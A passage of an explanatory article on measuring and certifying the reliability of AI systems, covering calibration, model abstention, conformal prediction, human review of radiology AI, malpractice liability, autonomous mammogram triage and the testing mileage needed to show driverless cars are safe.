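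Han and colleagues conclude that the combined score is more reliable than either of its parts. For GPT-5, its calibration error was 0.10, compared with 0.18 for stated confidence and 0.21 for agreement. Some of that gain comes simply from multiplying two percentages, which gives a lower number than either and so brings any overconfident model's score closer to its true accuracy. With so few cases, even a perfectly calibrated model would show an error of about 0.1 if its answers were spread evenly over ten bins.

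Using agreement between 20 runs to measure a model's confidence takes about 20 times as much computing as a single run, and it can't reveal an error that the model makes every time.

### Models that rarely decline

A model can also decline a question in words, without any confidence score. *Dissociating Answerability from Extraction in LLM Question Answering over Radiology Reports* (2026) measures two kinds of error in this behavior separately. The false-answer rate is the share of unanswerable questions that a model answers, and the over-abstention rate is the share of answerable questions that it declines. Both rates are needed because a model that declines every question has a false-answer rate of zero but is useless.

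Strong models still often answer when they should abstain, even when abstaining is one of the options. *CLEAR* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on written medical questions after removing the correct answer and adding an option to abstain. On difficult cases from the journal JAMA, with three wrong diagnoses left, GPT-5.2 chose "None of the Above" about half the time. It chose the abstention option 25% of the time when it was worded "I don't know" and 20% when it was worded "I need assistance". Picking one of the four options at random would give 25%.

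The wording matters for hospital software because a button labelled "refer to a radiologist" is closest to the phrasing that GPT-5.2 chose least. Some of the difference may be reasonable, since a model that has ruled out three diagnoses has a definite answer, "None of the Above", which is different from "I don't know". But that doesn't justify GPT-5.2's answers in the other 75% of cases, in which it picked a wrong diagnosis.

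Guo and colleagues also found that including "I don't know" as an answer option could increase the number of wrong answers. They define a "humility deficit" as a model's accuracy when the correct answer is present minus its abstention rate when the answer is absent. The deficit grew with model size in several families. This growth is limited evidence against large models, because a small model that guesses at random scores low on both measures and so has almost no deficit. More direct evidence is that some large models abstained less often than random guessing would. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised abstention by an average of 2 to 9 points, depending on the question set.

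Wang and Nalisnick (2026), in *Are Vision Language Models Robust to Classic Uncertainty Challenges?*, tested models on images that were ambiguous or didn't belong to the task. The models tended to follow the instruction to classify and answered confidently anyway. Telling them to abstain when uncertain produced near-perfect results in several tests with everyday photographs, but it failed when the task was to classify galaxies by shape.

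Wang and Nalisnick attribute the failure to a lack of specialised knowledge. A model that can't tell two kinds of galaxy apart may also be unable to tell which images are hard. A model that can't recognise a rare finding on an X-ray could have the same problem. Even where such an instruction works, it can make a model abstain more often when it should answer, as it did in Ahmed and colleagues' test.

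Wang and Nalisnick propose a check that needs no labelled data and helps predict whether prompting a model to abstain will work. It uses the variety in the captions the model writes for an image as a sign of the model's internal uncertainty.

### Conformal prediction

A hospital cannot learn from any of these methods how many errors to expect among the answers it accepts. Conformal prediction offers a related guarantee. It adds a step after the model produces its probabilities, and it works with any model, even a poor one.

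Suppose a hospital has 99 old films with confirmed diagnoses that the developers did not use in training. It runs the model on each film and records a score of one minus the probability the model gave to the true diagnosis, so a higher score means a worse prediction. For a 90% guarantee, the hospital sorts the scores and takes the 90th smallest. In general, with n films and a permitted miss rate α, the position is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

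If the 90th score is 0.8, the software lists, for each new film, every diagnosis to which the model gives a probability of at least 0.2. If the model gives pneumonia 0.70, fluid 0.25 and a normal chest 0.05, the list contains pneumonia and fluid. These lists will include the true diagnosis at least 90% of the time.

If the new film comes from the same source as the old ones, its score is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 positions among theirs. It therefore has a 90% chance of falling in the lowest 90, and whenever it does, the true diagnosis is on the list. Statisticians call this condition exchangeability, meaning that the order of the cases carries no information. The guarantee holds even for a poor model, but its lists will be long.

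The 90% guarantee is an average over all lists, so it doesn't apply to single-diagnosis lists alone. This matters if a hospital follows the natural policy of accepting the answer when the list has one diagnosis and handing the film to a radiologist when it has several. Suppose 1,000 films produce 500 single-diagnosis lists, 80 of which miss the correct diagnosis, and 500 longer lists, 20 of which miss it. Overall, 90% of the lists contain the correct diagnosis, but 16% of the accepted answers are wrong.

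### Learn-then-Test

Learn-then-Test addresses the accepted answers directly. It searches for a confidence threshold above which the error rate stays within a stated tolerance, and it works as follows:

1. The hospital chooses a tolerance, such as 20% errors among accepted answers, and a small chance, such as 5%, of approving a threshold that breaks it.
2. It runs the model on held-out labelled cases and records the confidence of each answer and whether the answer was right.
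3. For each candidate threshold, it counts the accepted answers and the errors among them, and calculates an upper bound on the true error rate. With 100 candidates, each bound may fail only 0.05% of the time, so that together they fail at most 5% of the time.
4. It keeps the lowest threshold whose bound is within the tolerance. If none qualifies, the method certifies nothing, and a person reads every case.

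A threshold guarantees an error rate only if the upper bound is within the tolerance, because a small sample can give a good result by chance. If a threshold accepts 200 cases and 20 are wrong, the observed error rate is 10% but the upper bound is about 19%, which passes a tolerance of 20%. With 30 errors, the observed rate is 15% but the bound is about 25%, so the threshold fails. Strict tolerances need many more labels. Even if every accepted answer is right, certifying an error rate of at most 5% takes 149 labelled answers, and 1% takes 757.

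Khanmohammadi and colleagues applied the method to five modestly sized open vision-language models and three sets of medical image questions. They compared nine confidence scores, some from probes that predict errors from a model's internal activations. They first used the scores without any medical training. The table shows five of the scores on SLAKE, a set of questions about CT, MRI and X-ray images. The last column gives the share of answers a hospital could accept at a 20% tolerance, under one guarantee covering all five models.

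| Confidence score | AUROC | Calibration error | Certified coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on real and blank images (BICR) | 0.70 | 20% | 6.0% |
| Probe on several layers (InternalInspector) | 0.68 | 3% | 7.6% |
| Average uncertainty per token | 0.66 | not applicable | 11.5% |
| Model's probability that its answer is right | 0.65 | 24% | 9.9% |
| Model's rating of its answer from 0 to 100 | 0.63 | 30% | 0% |

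A simple average of token uncertainty certified more than either the score with the best ranking or the score with the best calibration. AUROC measures ranking across all pairs of answers, but certification depends only on the most confident answers. A score can rank the middle of the list well and still place a few errors at the top, among the answers a hospital would accept.

These figures are low because one threshold had to serve five models whose accuracies ranged from 31% to 72%. When the researchers certified each model separately, the best score covered 48% to 55% of SLAKE answers for each of the three most accurate models. On PATH-VQA, a set of pathology questions on which the models averaged 40% accuracy, no score certified any answers across the five models.

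Using some of the local labels for training helped when there were enough of them. With 1,000 labelled SLAKE questions, using half to train a probe and half to certify its threshold raised coverage across the five models from 6.8% to 37.6%. On PATH-VQA, 2,500 labels raised it from zero to 11.4%. With only 500 SLAKE labels, however, one model's coverage was 48.7% when all of them were used to certify the threshold and 5.1% when half were used for training, because too few remained for certification.

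Skipping the certification is risky. Khanmohammadi and colleagues also tested thresholds that only kept the error rate below 20% on the labelled questions. On new questions, the error rate exceeded 20% for 14 of these 36 thresholds, compared with one in 20 of the certified ones. A fixed threshold of 0.8, which needs no labels, failed in 12 of 28 cases.

A 20% error rate would be far too high for most medical decisions. At 10%, neither way of using the labels produced a certificate that covered the five models together, and at 5% the researchers certified nothing. More accurate models should do better because the score would have fewer errors to detect. The labels are also imperfect because GPT-5-mini judged which answers were correct, though it agreed with a human annotator on 96.5% of a sample of free-form answers.

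A certified score may not be lower when a model ignores the image. Replacing the images with blank ones removed 61% of the models' correct answers, so the models were using the images in general. But on GMAI-MMBench, the largest of the three sets, some answers stayed the same when the researchers substituted an unrelated photograph. Of the nine scores, only the model's own probability of being right was lower for those answers; the trained probes' scores were not.

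### When the guarantee no longer applies

Both methods assume that new cases resemble the labelled ones, so distribution shift voids the guarantee. Suppose a hospital certifies a threshold at a 10% error tolerance. Of the answers it accepts, 95% concern adults, with a 5% error rate, and 5% concern children, with a 40% error rate, so the overall error rate is 6.75%. If the hospital then installs the software in a clinic where half of the accepted answers concern children, the overall rate rises to 22.5%, even though the model, the threshold and the confidence figures are unchanged.

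Even a small difference in how cases arise can matter. SLAKE asks nearly 12 questions about each image, and Khanmohammadi and colleagues split the questions at random, so the same image could appear in both the labelled and the test halves. Their main guarantee therefore covers new questions about familiar images, while a hospital would mostly have new images. When they treated the image as the unit, the trained probe's coverage fell from 37.6% to 30.6%, and no answers could be certified using the scores without medical training. Counting correlated answers as independent causes a similar error. It raised one probe's apparent coverage from 6.0% to 26.9%, but the threshold used then exceeded its tolerance on new questions.

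A hospital that expects more children can certify a separate threshold for them, or give children's films more weight in the calculation. Both remedies need enough labelled films of children, and neither helps with a change that nobody has noticed, such as an unannounced update to the model.

In daily use, a hospital gets most of its new labels from the cases the system hands over, because a radiologist reads those anyway. These are the low-confidence cases, so their labels can't show how often the accepted answers are wrong. To detect an unnoticed change, the hospital also needs a radiologist to reread a random sample of the accepted films. Among 100 such films from the new clinic, the radiologist would expect to find about 22 errors, compared with about seven in 100 from the original hospital.

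## Whether human review makes an unreliable system safe

The usual safeguard against an unreliable system is to have a person check its output before anyone acts on it. The calculations for System B assumed a radiologist who reads every film correctly, but real radiologists make mistakes too. *RADAR* (2026), a benchmark for checking radiology reports, gives a discrepancy rate of about 3–5% for routine readings, with higher rates in emergency departments.

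For review to work, the reviewer must also have time to examine the case, evidence that doesn't come from the system, the skill to judge that evidence, and the authority to overrule the result. A radiologist who has to approve 1,000 reports in an eight-hour day has about 29 seconds for each.

### How many errors a reader catches

Suppose 1,000 patients have a collapsed lung. The system misses 100 of them, and a radiologist working alone would also miss 10%. If their errors are independent, the radiologist catches 90 of the system's 100 misses, and 10 of the 1,000 patients, or 1%, remain undiagnosed. If the radiologist catches only 40, then 60 patients, or 6%, remain undiagnosed.

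Even a careful radiologist can have a catch rate that low. Suppose 100 of the collapsed lungs are hard to see and 900 are easy, and the system and the radiologist each miss 73% of the hard ones and 3% of the easy ones. Each still misses 10% overall. Even if neither influences the other, both miss about 53 of the hard cases and one of the easy ones, so about 54 patients go undiagnosed.

The catch rate falls further if the system's answer sways the radiologist. Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over one's own evidence. Having radiologists read the film before they see the system's answer should reduce this bias, but it won't help with a film that is hard for both the radiologist and the system.

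A reviewer can also do harm by overruling a correct answer. If e is the system's error rate, c the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and f the share of its correct answers that the reviewer spoils, then

final error rate = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f

With e at 10% and c at 40%, review lowers the error rate only if f is below 4.4%. With e at 1% and the same c, f has to be below 0.4%. As systems improve, review therefore becomes more likely to raise the error rate.

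### Evidence from image reading

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms, each with a suggested grade that supposedly came from an AI system. Some suggestions were deliberately wrong. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience chose the correct grade about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced chose correctly 20% of the time and the most experienced 46%. Experience offered only partial protection, though the drop in accuracy reflects both the help from correct suggestions and the harm from wrong ones.

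Michael Bernstein of Brown University, who studies how radiologists work with AI, told AJMC (2026) that his group had found the same kind of harm. A mistake by the AI could lead radiologists to misjudge a case they had judged correctly without the AI.

Most of the evidence in favour of review comes from average results. Imaging Technology News' *New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI* (2026) presents results from Aidoc, whose First Read software drafts radiology reports. Specialists rated more than 20,000 reports without knowing which radiologists had used a draft. The table shows how often they found a discrepancy likely to matter clinically.

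| Scan | Without AI draft | With AI draft |
|---|---|---|
| CT | 4.4% | 2.4% |
| Chest X-ray | 4.8% | 3.3% |

The rates without a draft are typical of ordinary practice, so the comparison doesn't depend on unusually poor radiologists. But Aidoc calls the study preliminary and was evaluating its own product, which is still investigational. Aidoc (2026) reports that the US Food and Drug Administration gave the chest X-ray version a "breakthrough" designation in June 2026, but this speeds up a review and is not an approval. The reliability of the comparison also depends on how closely the two groups of cases and readers match.

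Even if the improvement is real, automation bias may still be causing some errors. A fall from 44 to 24 discrepancies per 1,000 CT scans could mean that the drafts prevented 20 errors and caused none, or that they prevented 35 and caused 15. Distinguishing between these possibilities would require looking separately at the cases in which the draft was wrong.

Northwestern Medicine in Illinois has used AI-drafted X-ray reports in routine care. Physics World reports that documentation became 15.5% more efficient on average while accuracy held steady. If the time saved comes from typing less, radiologists still have as much time to examine each image.

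Another arrangement is for the AI and a person to read each case separately. In *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening*, both graded photographs of the back of the eye, and an arbitrator settled disagreements. This needed much less human reading than two human graders and performed about as well in some settings. It avoids automation bias, but it can't catch a mistake when both readers give the same wrong grade, because the arbitrator sees only the photographs they disagree on.

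### Showing each input's advice separately

If a multimodal system reported what it concluded from each input, a reviewer might see when the inputs disagreed and check those cases more carefully. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) tested this idea at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology with 240 people who had experience of buying or evaluating used cars.

Each participant judged whether the asking price was reasonable in 16 car advertisements, with advice from GPT-5.1 that was right 75% of the time. The researchers had queried the model three times about each car, once with only the photographs, once with only the specifications, and once with both. Some participants saw only the overall advice, while others also saw the separate assessments, written explanations, or both.

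| What participants saw | Followed correct advice | Overruled wrong advice | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall advice | 68% | 44% | 61.8% |
| Overall and separate advice | 72% | 36% | 63.1% |
| Overall advice, explained | 72% | 40% | 63.9% |
| Overall and separate advice, explained | 77% | 35% | 66.9% |

Participants who saw more information followed the advice more often, whether it was right or wrong. Their accuracy rose because the advice was usually right, not because they got better at spotting errors. The two groups shown separate assessments overruled 36% of the wrong advice, compared with 42% in the groups without them. The gain in overall accuracy from showing the assessments was too small to distinguish from chance.

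The effect came from cars on which the two assessments agreed, where showing both assessments cut the share of wrong advice that participants overruled from 37.5% to 25%. When the assessments disagreed, showing them made almost no difference, although the researchers had expected it to help in those cases. Participants evidently took agreement as confirmation, but both assessments came from the same model and could share the same mistake.

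The researchers chose the cars so that the advice was equally accurate whether the assessments agreed or not. In a real system, disagreement may well predict errors, and users who get feedback might learn to use it. The result for cases where the assessments agreed but the advice was wrong rests on only eight cars. Mishra and colleagues suggest showing the separate assessments only when they conflict and telling users what a conflict means for reliability, but nobody has tested that version on these participants.

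Every group did worse than it would have done by accepting all the model's advice, which was right 75% of the time. Participants corrected 39% of the model's errors, which alone would have cut the error rate from 25% to about 15%, but they also overruled 28% of its correct answers, which raised the final rate to 36%. They were amateurs judging car prices for a fixed fee, so the numbers don't carry over to radiologists. The pattern is common, though. Mishra and colleagues cite a review of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than whichever of the two was better alone.

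### Skill loss

Reviewers may lose their own skill as they come to rely on the system. Budzyń and colleagues (2025, *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*) studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight possible polyps during colonoscopy. They compared colonoscopies done without the AI, 795 from the three months before its introduction and 648 from the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

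A fall of that size is unlikely to be due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.6 to 10.5 points. But the study was observational, so the fall may have had other causes. Once doctors had the AI, they may have examined different kinds of patients without it, or they may have been busier in the second period. I think the result is a good reason to measure unaided skill regularly, but weaker evidence of how much skill doctors lose. The 19 doctors were all experienced, so the study provides no evidence about trainees who never learn to work without the tool.

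Skill loss matters most when the system fails, because hospitals usually plan to fall back on people.

### The legal risk of disagreeing

A reviewer with the authority to overrule the system may still be afraid to do so. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes two mock malpractice cases that Bernstein and colleagues ran with potential jurors. In one, a radiologist missed a brain bleed and the patient suffered permanent brain damage. In the other, a radiologist missed a lung cancer and the patient died.

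In results first published in *NEJM AI* in 2025, 72.9% of jurors in one case and 78.7% in another sided with the patient when the radiologist had rejected the AI's warning of an abnormality. Jurors were more lenient when the AI had also missed the abnormality, even though the radiologist's mistake was the same. A radiologist who thinks an alarm is false therefore has a reason to order another scan anyway, which costs money and worries the patient. Cheng and Shroff (2025) note in *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence* that jurors who had data on the AI's accuracy blamed the radiologist less.

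The pressure on doctors to follow AI advice depends on whether the advice is standard. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, gave 1,202 US adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German doctors the case of a cancer patient harmed by a dose of chemotherapy. They varied whether the AI had recommended the standard dose and whether the doctor had followed the recommendation. On a seven-point scale of reasonableness, Americans gave a doctor who accepted a standard recommendation 5.45 and one who rejected it 4.74. When the AI recommended a non-standard dose, they gave a doctor who accepted it 5.16 and one who rejected it 5.03, which is no real difference.

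German doctors, whose colleagues advise the courts in such cases, also judged rejecting standard advice more harshly, at 5.31 against 6.03. The American results match those of an earlier experiment with 2,000 people, *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021). So the law seems to push doctors towards AI advice that matches normal practice, rather than towards whatever the AI recommends. Such advice is usually harmless but occasionally wrong for the individual patient.

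Radiologists still sometimes overrule AI. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026), a study of scans for blood clots in the lungs, the AI reported a clot and the radiologist did not in 1.74% of 53,880 scans. These roughly 940 scans made up one in six of the AI's positive results. The figure doesn't show who was right, but if one of those patients later died of a clot, the AI's stored result could become evidence in court.

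Having radiologists read each scan both before and after the AI does may ease the pressure. Bernstein's group repeated the brain-bleed case with two versions of the radiologist's routine. Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that jurors were almost 50% more likely to side with the patient when the radiologist had read the scan only once, after the AI flagged it, than when the radiologist had read it both before and after. Reading first also protects the radiologist's independent judgement, so the practice serves both legal and medical interests. However, it takes more time, and AJMC (2026) adds that nobody knows whether it would reduce liability when the AI misses the abnormality.

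### Reports that no radiologist reads

In September 2026, the Berlin company Vara announced European certification for software that can report a screening mammogram as normal without a radiologist reading it. Vara (2026) calls this the first such certificate for breast AI anywhere. The US regulator had already authorised an autonomous diagnostic system in 2018, IDx-DR, which looks for diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs.

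Vara's certificate covers what the company calls autonomous triage. The software may close only the examinations it classes as clearly normal, and at least one radiologist reads each of the others. The Next Web's *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone* reports that the certificate applies to organised screening programmes and excludes women with symptoms. Whether a programme may use the software depends on national guidelines, and Vara's chief executive, Jonas Muff, doesn't expect programmes to adopt it straight away. A notified body, one of the organisations that certify medical devices for the European market, assessed the software, but Vara has not said which one.

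The main published evidence, which Vara cites, is PRAIM, its 2025 study of 463,094 women at 12 German sites. Radiologists using the software found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.7 without it. (Vara's announcement gives 461,818 women, which The Next Web could not find in the paper.) PRAIM is good evidence for AI as an aid, though radiologists chose when to use it, so the two groups of women may have differed. Because people still read the mammograms, the study didn't test what happens to women whose images nobody reads.

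Closer evidence comes from a Norwegian study, described by Yao and Chae (2026) in *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening*, in which researchers ran a commercial AI model on 30,724 past examinations. Letting the model screen out low-risk examinations would have cut human reading by about 70% and missed 2.7% of the cancers that screening had found. This was a retrospective calculation on three-dimensional mammograms, and it doesn't establish how Vara's software would perform. Radiologists miss cancers too, so missing 2.7% may be acceptable if they use the time saved to find others.

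Vara attributes the certification largely to a monitoring system, ATMON. It tracks changes in the mammography equipment, daily performance signals, and rates of cancer detection and recall, and returns a site to full human reading when these move outside set limits. This is a sensible defence against distribution shift, but it is weak against cancers the software misses, which may stay hidden until a woman develops symptoms or attends her next screening.

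At a site that screens 10,000 women a year, with 67 detectable cancers among them, the software would miss about two cancers at the Norwegian rate and about four if that rate doubled. Chance alone typically moves the yearly number of cancers up or down by about eight, so the detection rate would not reveal the change. ATMON could catch a faulty scanner quickly, but noticing a gradual rise in missed cancers would require data from many sites, or radiologists rereading a random sample of the examinations the software had cleared.

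The fallback also needs enough radiologists with the right skills. If a site has cut its staff because the software closes most examinations, it can't immediately go back to having radiologists read all of them. Its radiologists will also have got used to a different mix of images. If the software closes 70% of examinations and leaves nearly all the cancers for radiologists, about one in 46 of the examinations they read would show cancer, instead of one in 150.

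### When a person can't step in

A screening programme can spend days deciding whether to take back control from an AI system, but a driver may have only seconds. If the driver needs three seconds to look up, understand the scene and steer, a car at 110 km/h travels 92 metres in that time. Someone who has watched a system work well for hours will also find it hard to stay ready to intervene. In 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while its safety driver was looking at a phone.

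Driverless cars therefore need automatic checks that work at the speed of the car. People can still oversee the fleet, as California's regulator did when it barred Waymo from freeways, but they act only after the first incidents.

This supports a common argument that the more autonomy a system has, the more reliable it should have to be. The table shows why, using the earlier formula and ignoring cases where the reviewer changes a correct answer to a wrong one. In each row, 1% of cases end in an error.

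| Share of the system's errors that the reviewer catches | Highest acceptable system error rate |
|---|---|
| 90% | 10% |
| 40% | 1.7% |
| 10% | 1.1% |
| No review | 1% |

The argument fails when the review is nominal. A system whose reviewer catches 10% of its errors has to be almost as reliable as one that works alone, yet its developer can call it an aid and ask for a lower standard. The required reliability should depend on the measured catch rate, regardless of the reviewer's job title. Letting a system decide a narrow set of easy cases alone, as in Vara's certificate, may even be safer than having a person hurriedly check every case.

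Hospitals can measure how often their reviewers catch errors. A radiology department could take a few hundred old films with established diagnoses, attach drafts with a known error to 100 of them and correct drafts to the rest, and have its radiologists read them at their normal pace. If they corrected 40 of the 100 errors, the true catch rate would probably lie between 30% and 50%. The films with correct drafts would show how often the radiologists change a right answer to a wrong one. Mixing the films into ordinary working days would give a more realistic result than a special session, because people who know they are being tested look harder. The department would need a safeguard to keep the false drafts out of patients' records.

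## How much testing would demonstrate reliability

A few hundred old films are enough to measure how often radiologists catch planted errors, because the department decides how many errors to plant. The system's own serious errors may be rare, and showing that they are rare takes far more cases.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system handles n independent cases without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

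(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* gives the exact formula for small medical trials. With no adverse events in 20 patients, the true rate could still be as high as 14%.

A hospital therefore needs 30,000 cases without a failure to support a failure rate of at most 1 in 10,000. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes how drug-safety specialists apply the same rule to side effects that never appeared in a trial, both overall and within age groups. If 3,000 of the hospital's 30,000 films are of children, the test supports a failure rate of at most 1 in 1,000 for children.

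With one failure, the hospital needs about 47,000 cases to support the same claim, and with ten it needs about 170,000. Even a good system would find it hard to complete 30,000 cases without a failure. One that fails on average once in 20,000 cases, half the allowed rate, would pass only 22% of the time. To pass 90% of the time, a system would have to fail no more than once in about 285,000 cases.

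### One failure per billion hours

It would take three billion failure-free hours of testing, or about 340,000 years, to support a claim that a system meets aviation's target of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Running 10,000 copies at once would cut that to 34 years, provided the software stayed unchanged throughout the test.

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993), a NASA paper, examined and rejected the ways around lengthy testing. One was to extrapolate from how the failure rate falls as engineers fix bugs. In one test program, the failure rate per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would need 23 fixes to reach the aviation-style target, and finding the last of those bugs alone would take about 340,000 years.

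Another approach was to have separate teams write several versions of a program and let them vote. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours. If failures are independent, two versions fail together about once in ten billion hours. If they actually fail together once in ten million hours, a test lasting 100 years would probably show no joint failure. Butler and Finelli also cite an experiment in which 27 versions of one program ran on a million inputs, and joint failures were much more common than independence would predict.

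Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by a Bayesian route, which starts from a prior belief and updates it with the test results. For an assessor who begins with no knowledge, a program that has run for t₀ hours without failure has this chance of surviving another t hours:

R = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has a 50% chance of running for another 1,000 without failure. Testing and repair also bring diminishing returns, because the bugs that cause the most failures tend to appear first. In one command-and-control system, total testing time rose almost twelvefold between the 40th and 130th failures, while the average time between failures rose less than fourfold.

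These results are over 30 years old, but they depend on arithmetic about rare events, which better software doesn't change. One exception, which matters for medical AI, is a system that receives inputs rarely and processes them quickly. Butler and Finelli calculated that a system that receives one input a day, and processes it in a tenth of a second, could in theory meet the same standard after 1.3 years of accelerated testing. They set this case aside because flight controls receive many inputs a second. An X-ray reader is much closer to it, since a hospital can run 30,000 stored films through the reader in days, although finding that many films with reliable diagnoses is difficult.

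### Waymo's 271 million miles

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report from the US research organisation RAND, applied the same reasoning to driverless cars. It used American drivers' 2013 rates of 1.09 deaths and 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles to calculate how far a fleet would have to drive to answer three questions with 95% confidence.

| What the fleet has to show | Miles needed for deaths | Miles needed for injuries |
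|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than the human one, after no failures at all | 275 million | 3.9 million |
| Its own rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
| A rate below the human one, if it is really 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million |

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove safety by test driving before they put the cars on sale.

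Waymo has since driven almost that distance in its passenger service. It reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, and compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas.

| Crashes per million miles | Human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 3.77 | 0.67 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 1.61 | 0.29 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 0.01 | 95% |

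The reduction in injury crashes is far too large to be due to chance. Waymo had about 180 injury crashes, but at the human rate it would have had more than 1,000. It had about three crashes with a serious injury or death, compared with an expected 58. A count of three is compatible with a long-run average of nearly nine, but even that average would be 85% below the expected number.

Waymo doesn't report deaths separately because it has too few miles for a statistically significant result. RAND's 275 million miles also had to be free of deaths, but in January 2025 a person died when a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo. The Waymo did not cause the crash, but comparisons of this kind count crashes regardless of fault. Counting that death, the upper bound on Waymo's death rate is 1.75 per 100 million miles. Without it, the bound would be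 1.10, just above RAND's rate for human drivers.

Showing that Waymo's death rate is lower than the human rate may take fewer miles than RAND's 11 billion, because that figure is for an improvement of only 20%. If Waymo's true rate were 80% below RAND's human rate, about 580 million miles would have a good chance of showing that it was lower. The fleet had driven over 220 million miles through March (Quartz, 2026), so it was adding roughly 50 million a quarter and could reach 580 million around the end of 2027. RAND's human rate is a rough comparison, though, because it covers every kind of road and vehicle in the country.

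Waymo did this analysis itself, using crash reports that federal rules require. It published the underlying data and followed methods that its researchers had described in peer-reviewed journals. An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety supports the direction of the result. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports that the institute analysed about 50 million Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 and found 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than for human drivers. Only in Austin was Waymo's rate higher than that of human drivers. Waymo's own figures show 84% fewer injury crashes there, but they run through June 2026 and leave out crashes without injuries, so both results can be right.

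The size of the reduction also depends on which human drivers are used for comparison. Waymo's benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers, which is appropriate for measuring the effect on today's roads but sets a low standard for a machine that can't get drunk. The benchmark also adjusts for an estimate that 32% of human injury crashes go unreported. Without this adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%. The figures for serious injuries and airbag deployments are not adjusted for underreporting.

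Waymo cites a study with the insurer Swiss Re, covering 25 million miles, in which its cars had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human-driven cars overall. They had 90% fewer than recent human-driven models, a stricter comparison, so the age of the human-driven cars explains little of the difference.

The record is consistent with Waymo's recalls partly because the comparison covers only surface streets, which excludes the freeway closures that Waymo's cars drove into. The comparison also counts only crashes, so it leaves out dangerous behavior such as passing a stopped school bus without hitting anyone.

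### What breaks the calculation

The rule of three assumes that the system stays the same. Pan and colleagues say that evidence applies only to the exact configuration tested, so any part that a change affects needs retesting. Littlewood and Strigini add that a bad repair can make a program worse by any amount, and that only a long run without failures would show that a repair had not made it worse.

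Waymo pools the miles from all its software versions because, it says, smaller groups would give less certain results. It reviews each new release separately. Suppose it released a new version every month and drove each one 17 million miles. About 11 injury crashes would be expected at Waymo's average rate, compared with 64 at the human rate, so a month would be enough to show that the new version was still much better than human drivers at avoiding injuries. But a month without a death would support an upper bound no lower than 18 deaths per 100 million miles, which is 16 times RAND's human rate.

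A change of location has a similar effect. Waymo's reduction in injury crashes ranges from 65% in Los Angeles to 90% in San Francisco, mainly because the human crash rate in San Francisco is much higher. None of the five areas has much snow, so the record provides little evidence about how the cars would perform in a Chicago winter. Quartz mentions a related concern among analysts that the cars drive only on urban roads Waymo has already mapped.

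The cases also have to be independent. Pan and colleagues analysed 479 disengagements (occasions when a test car left autonomous mode) in California between December 2017 and November 2019. If the events had been independent, the variance of the monthly counts would have been about equal to their average. It was twice the average for Waymo and three times the average for Pony AI, another developer. Waymo's disengagement rate seemed to be falling by 2% a month, but after allowing for the extra variance, the researchers could not distinguish the fall from no change.

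When the variance is doubled, 30,000 cases provide roughly as much information as 15,000 independent ones, so a tester would need 60,000 to match 30,000 independent ones. Several films of each patient can have this effect, as can a fault that appears only on one scanner. After a test with no failures, the tester can't estimate the extra variance from the results and has to rely on knowledge of how the cases arose.

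Errors in the labels also limit what a test can demonstrate. If 1% of the labelled diagnoses in a set of 30,000 films are wrong, a perfect system will appear to fail 300 times. Specialists can re-examine those 300 films and correct the labels, but they are unlikely to re-examine films on which the system and the label agree, including those on which both are wrong. If both were wrong on ten films, the actual failure rate would be 1 in 3,000 in a test that seemed to support 1 in 10,000.

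### Stress tests and simulation

Running enough ordinary test cases is often impractical, so testers can concentrate on the cases most likely to cause failures. Suppose police officers direct traffic in 1% of the scenes a self-driving car encounters. Ordinary driving would have to cover about 300,000 scenes to include 3,000 with an officer, but a test team can stage or select those 3,000. If the car handles all of them correctly, the team can be 95% confident that it fails in at most 1 in 1,000 such scenes, which would add at most 1 in 100,000 to its overall failure rate.

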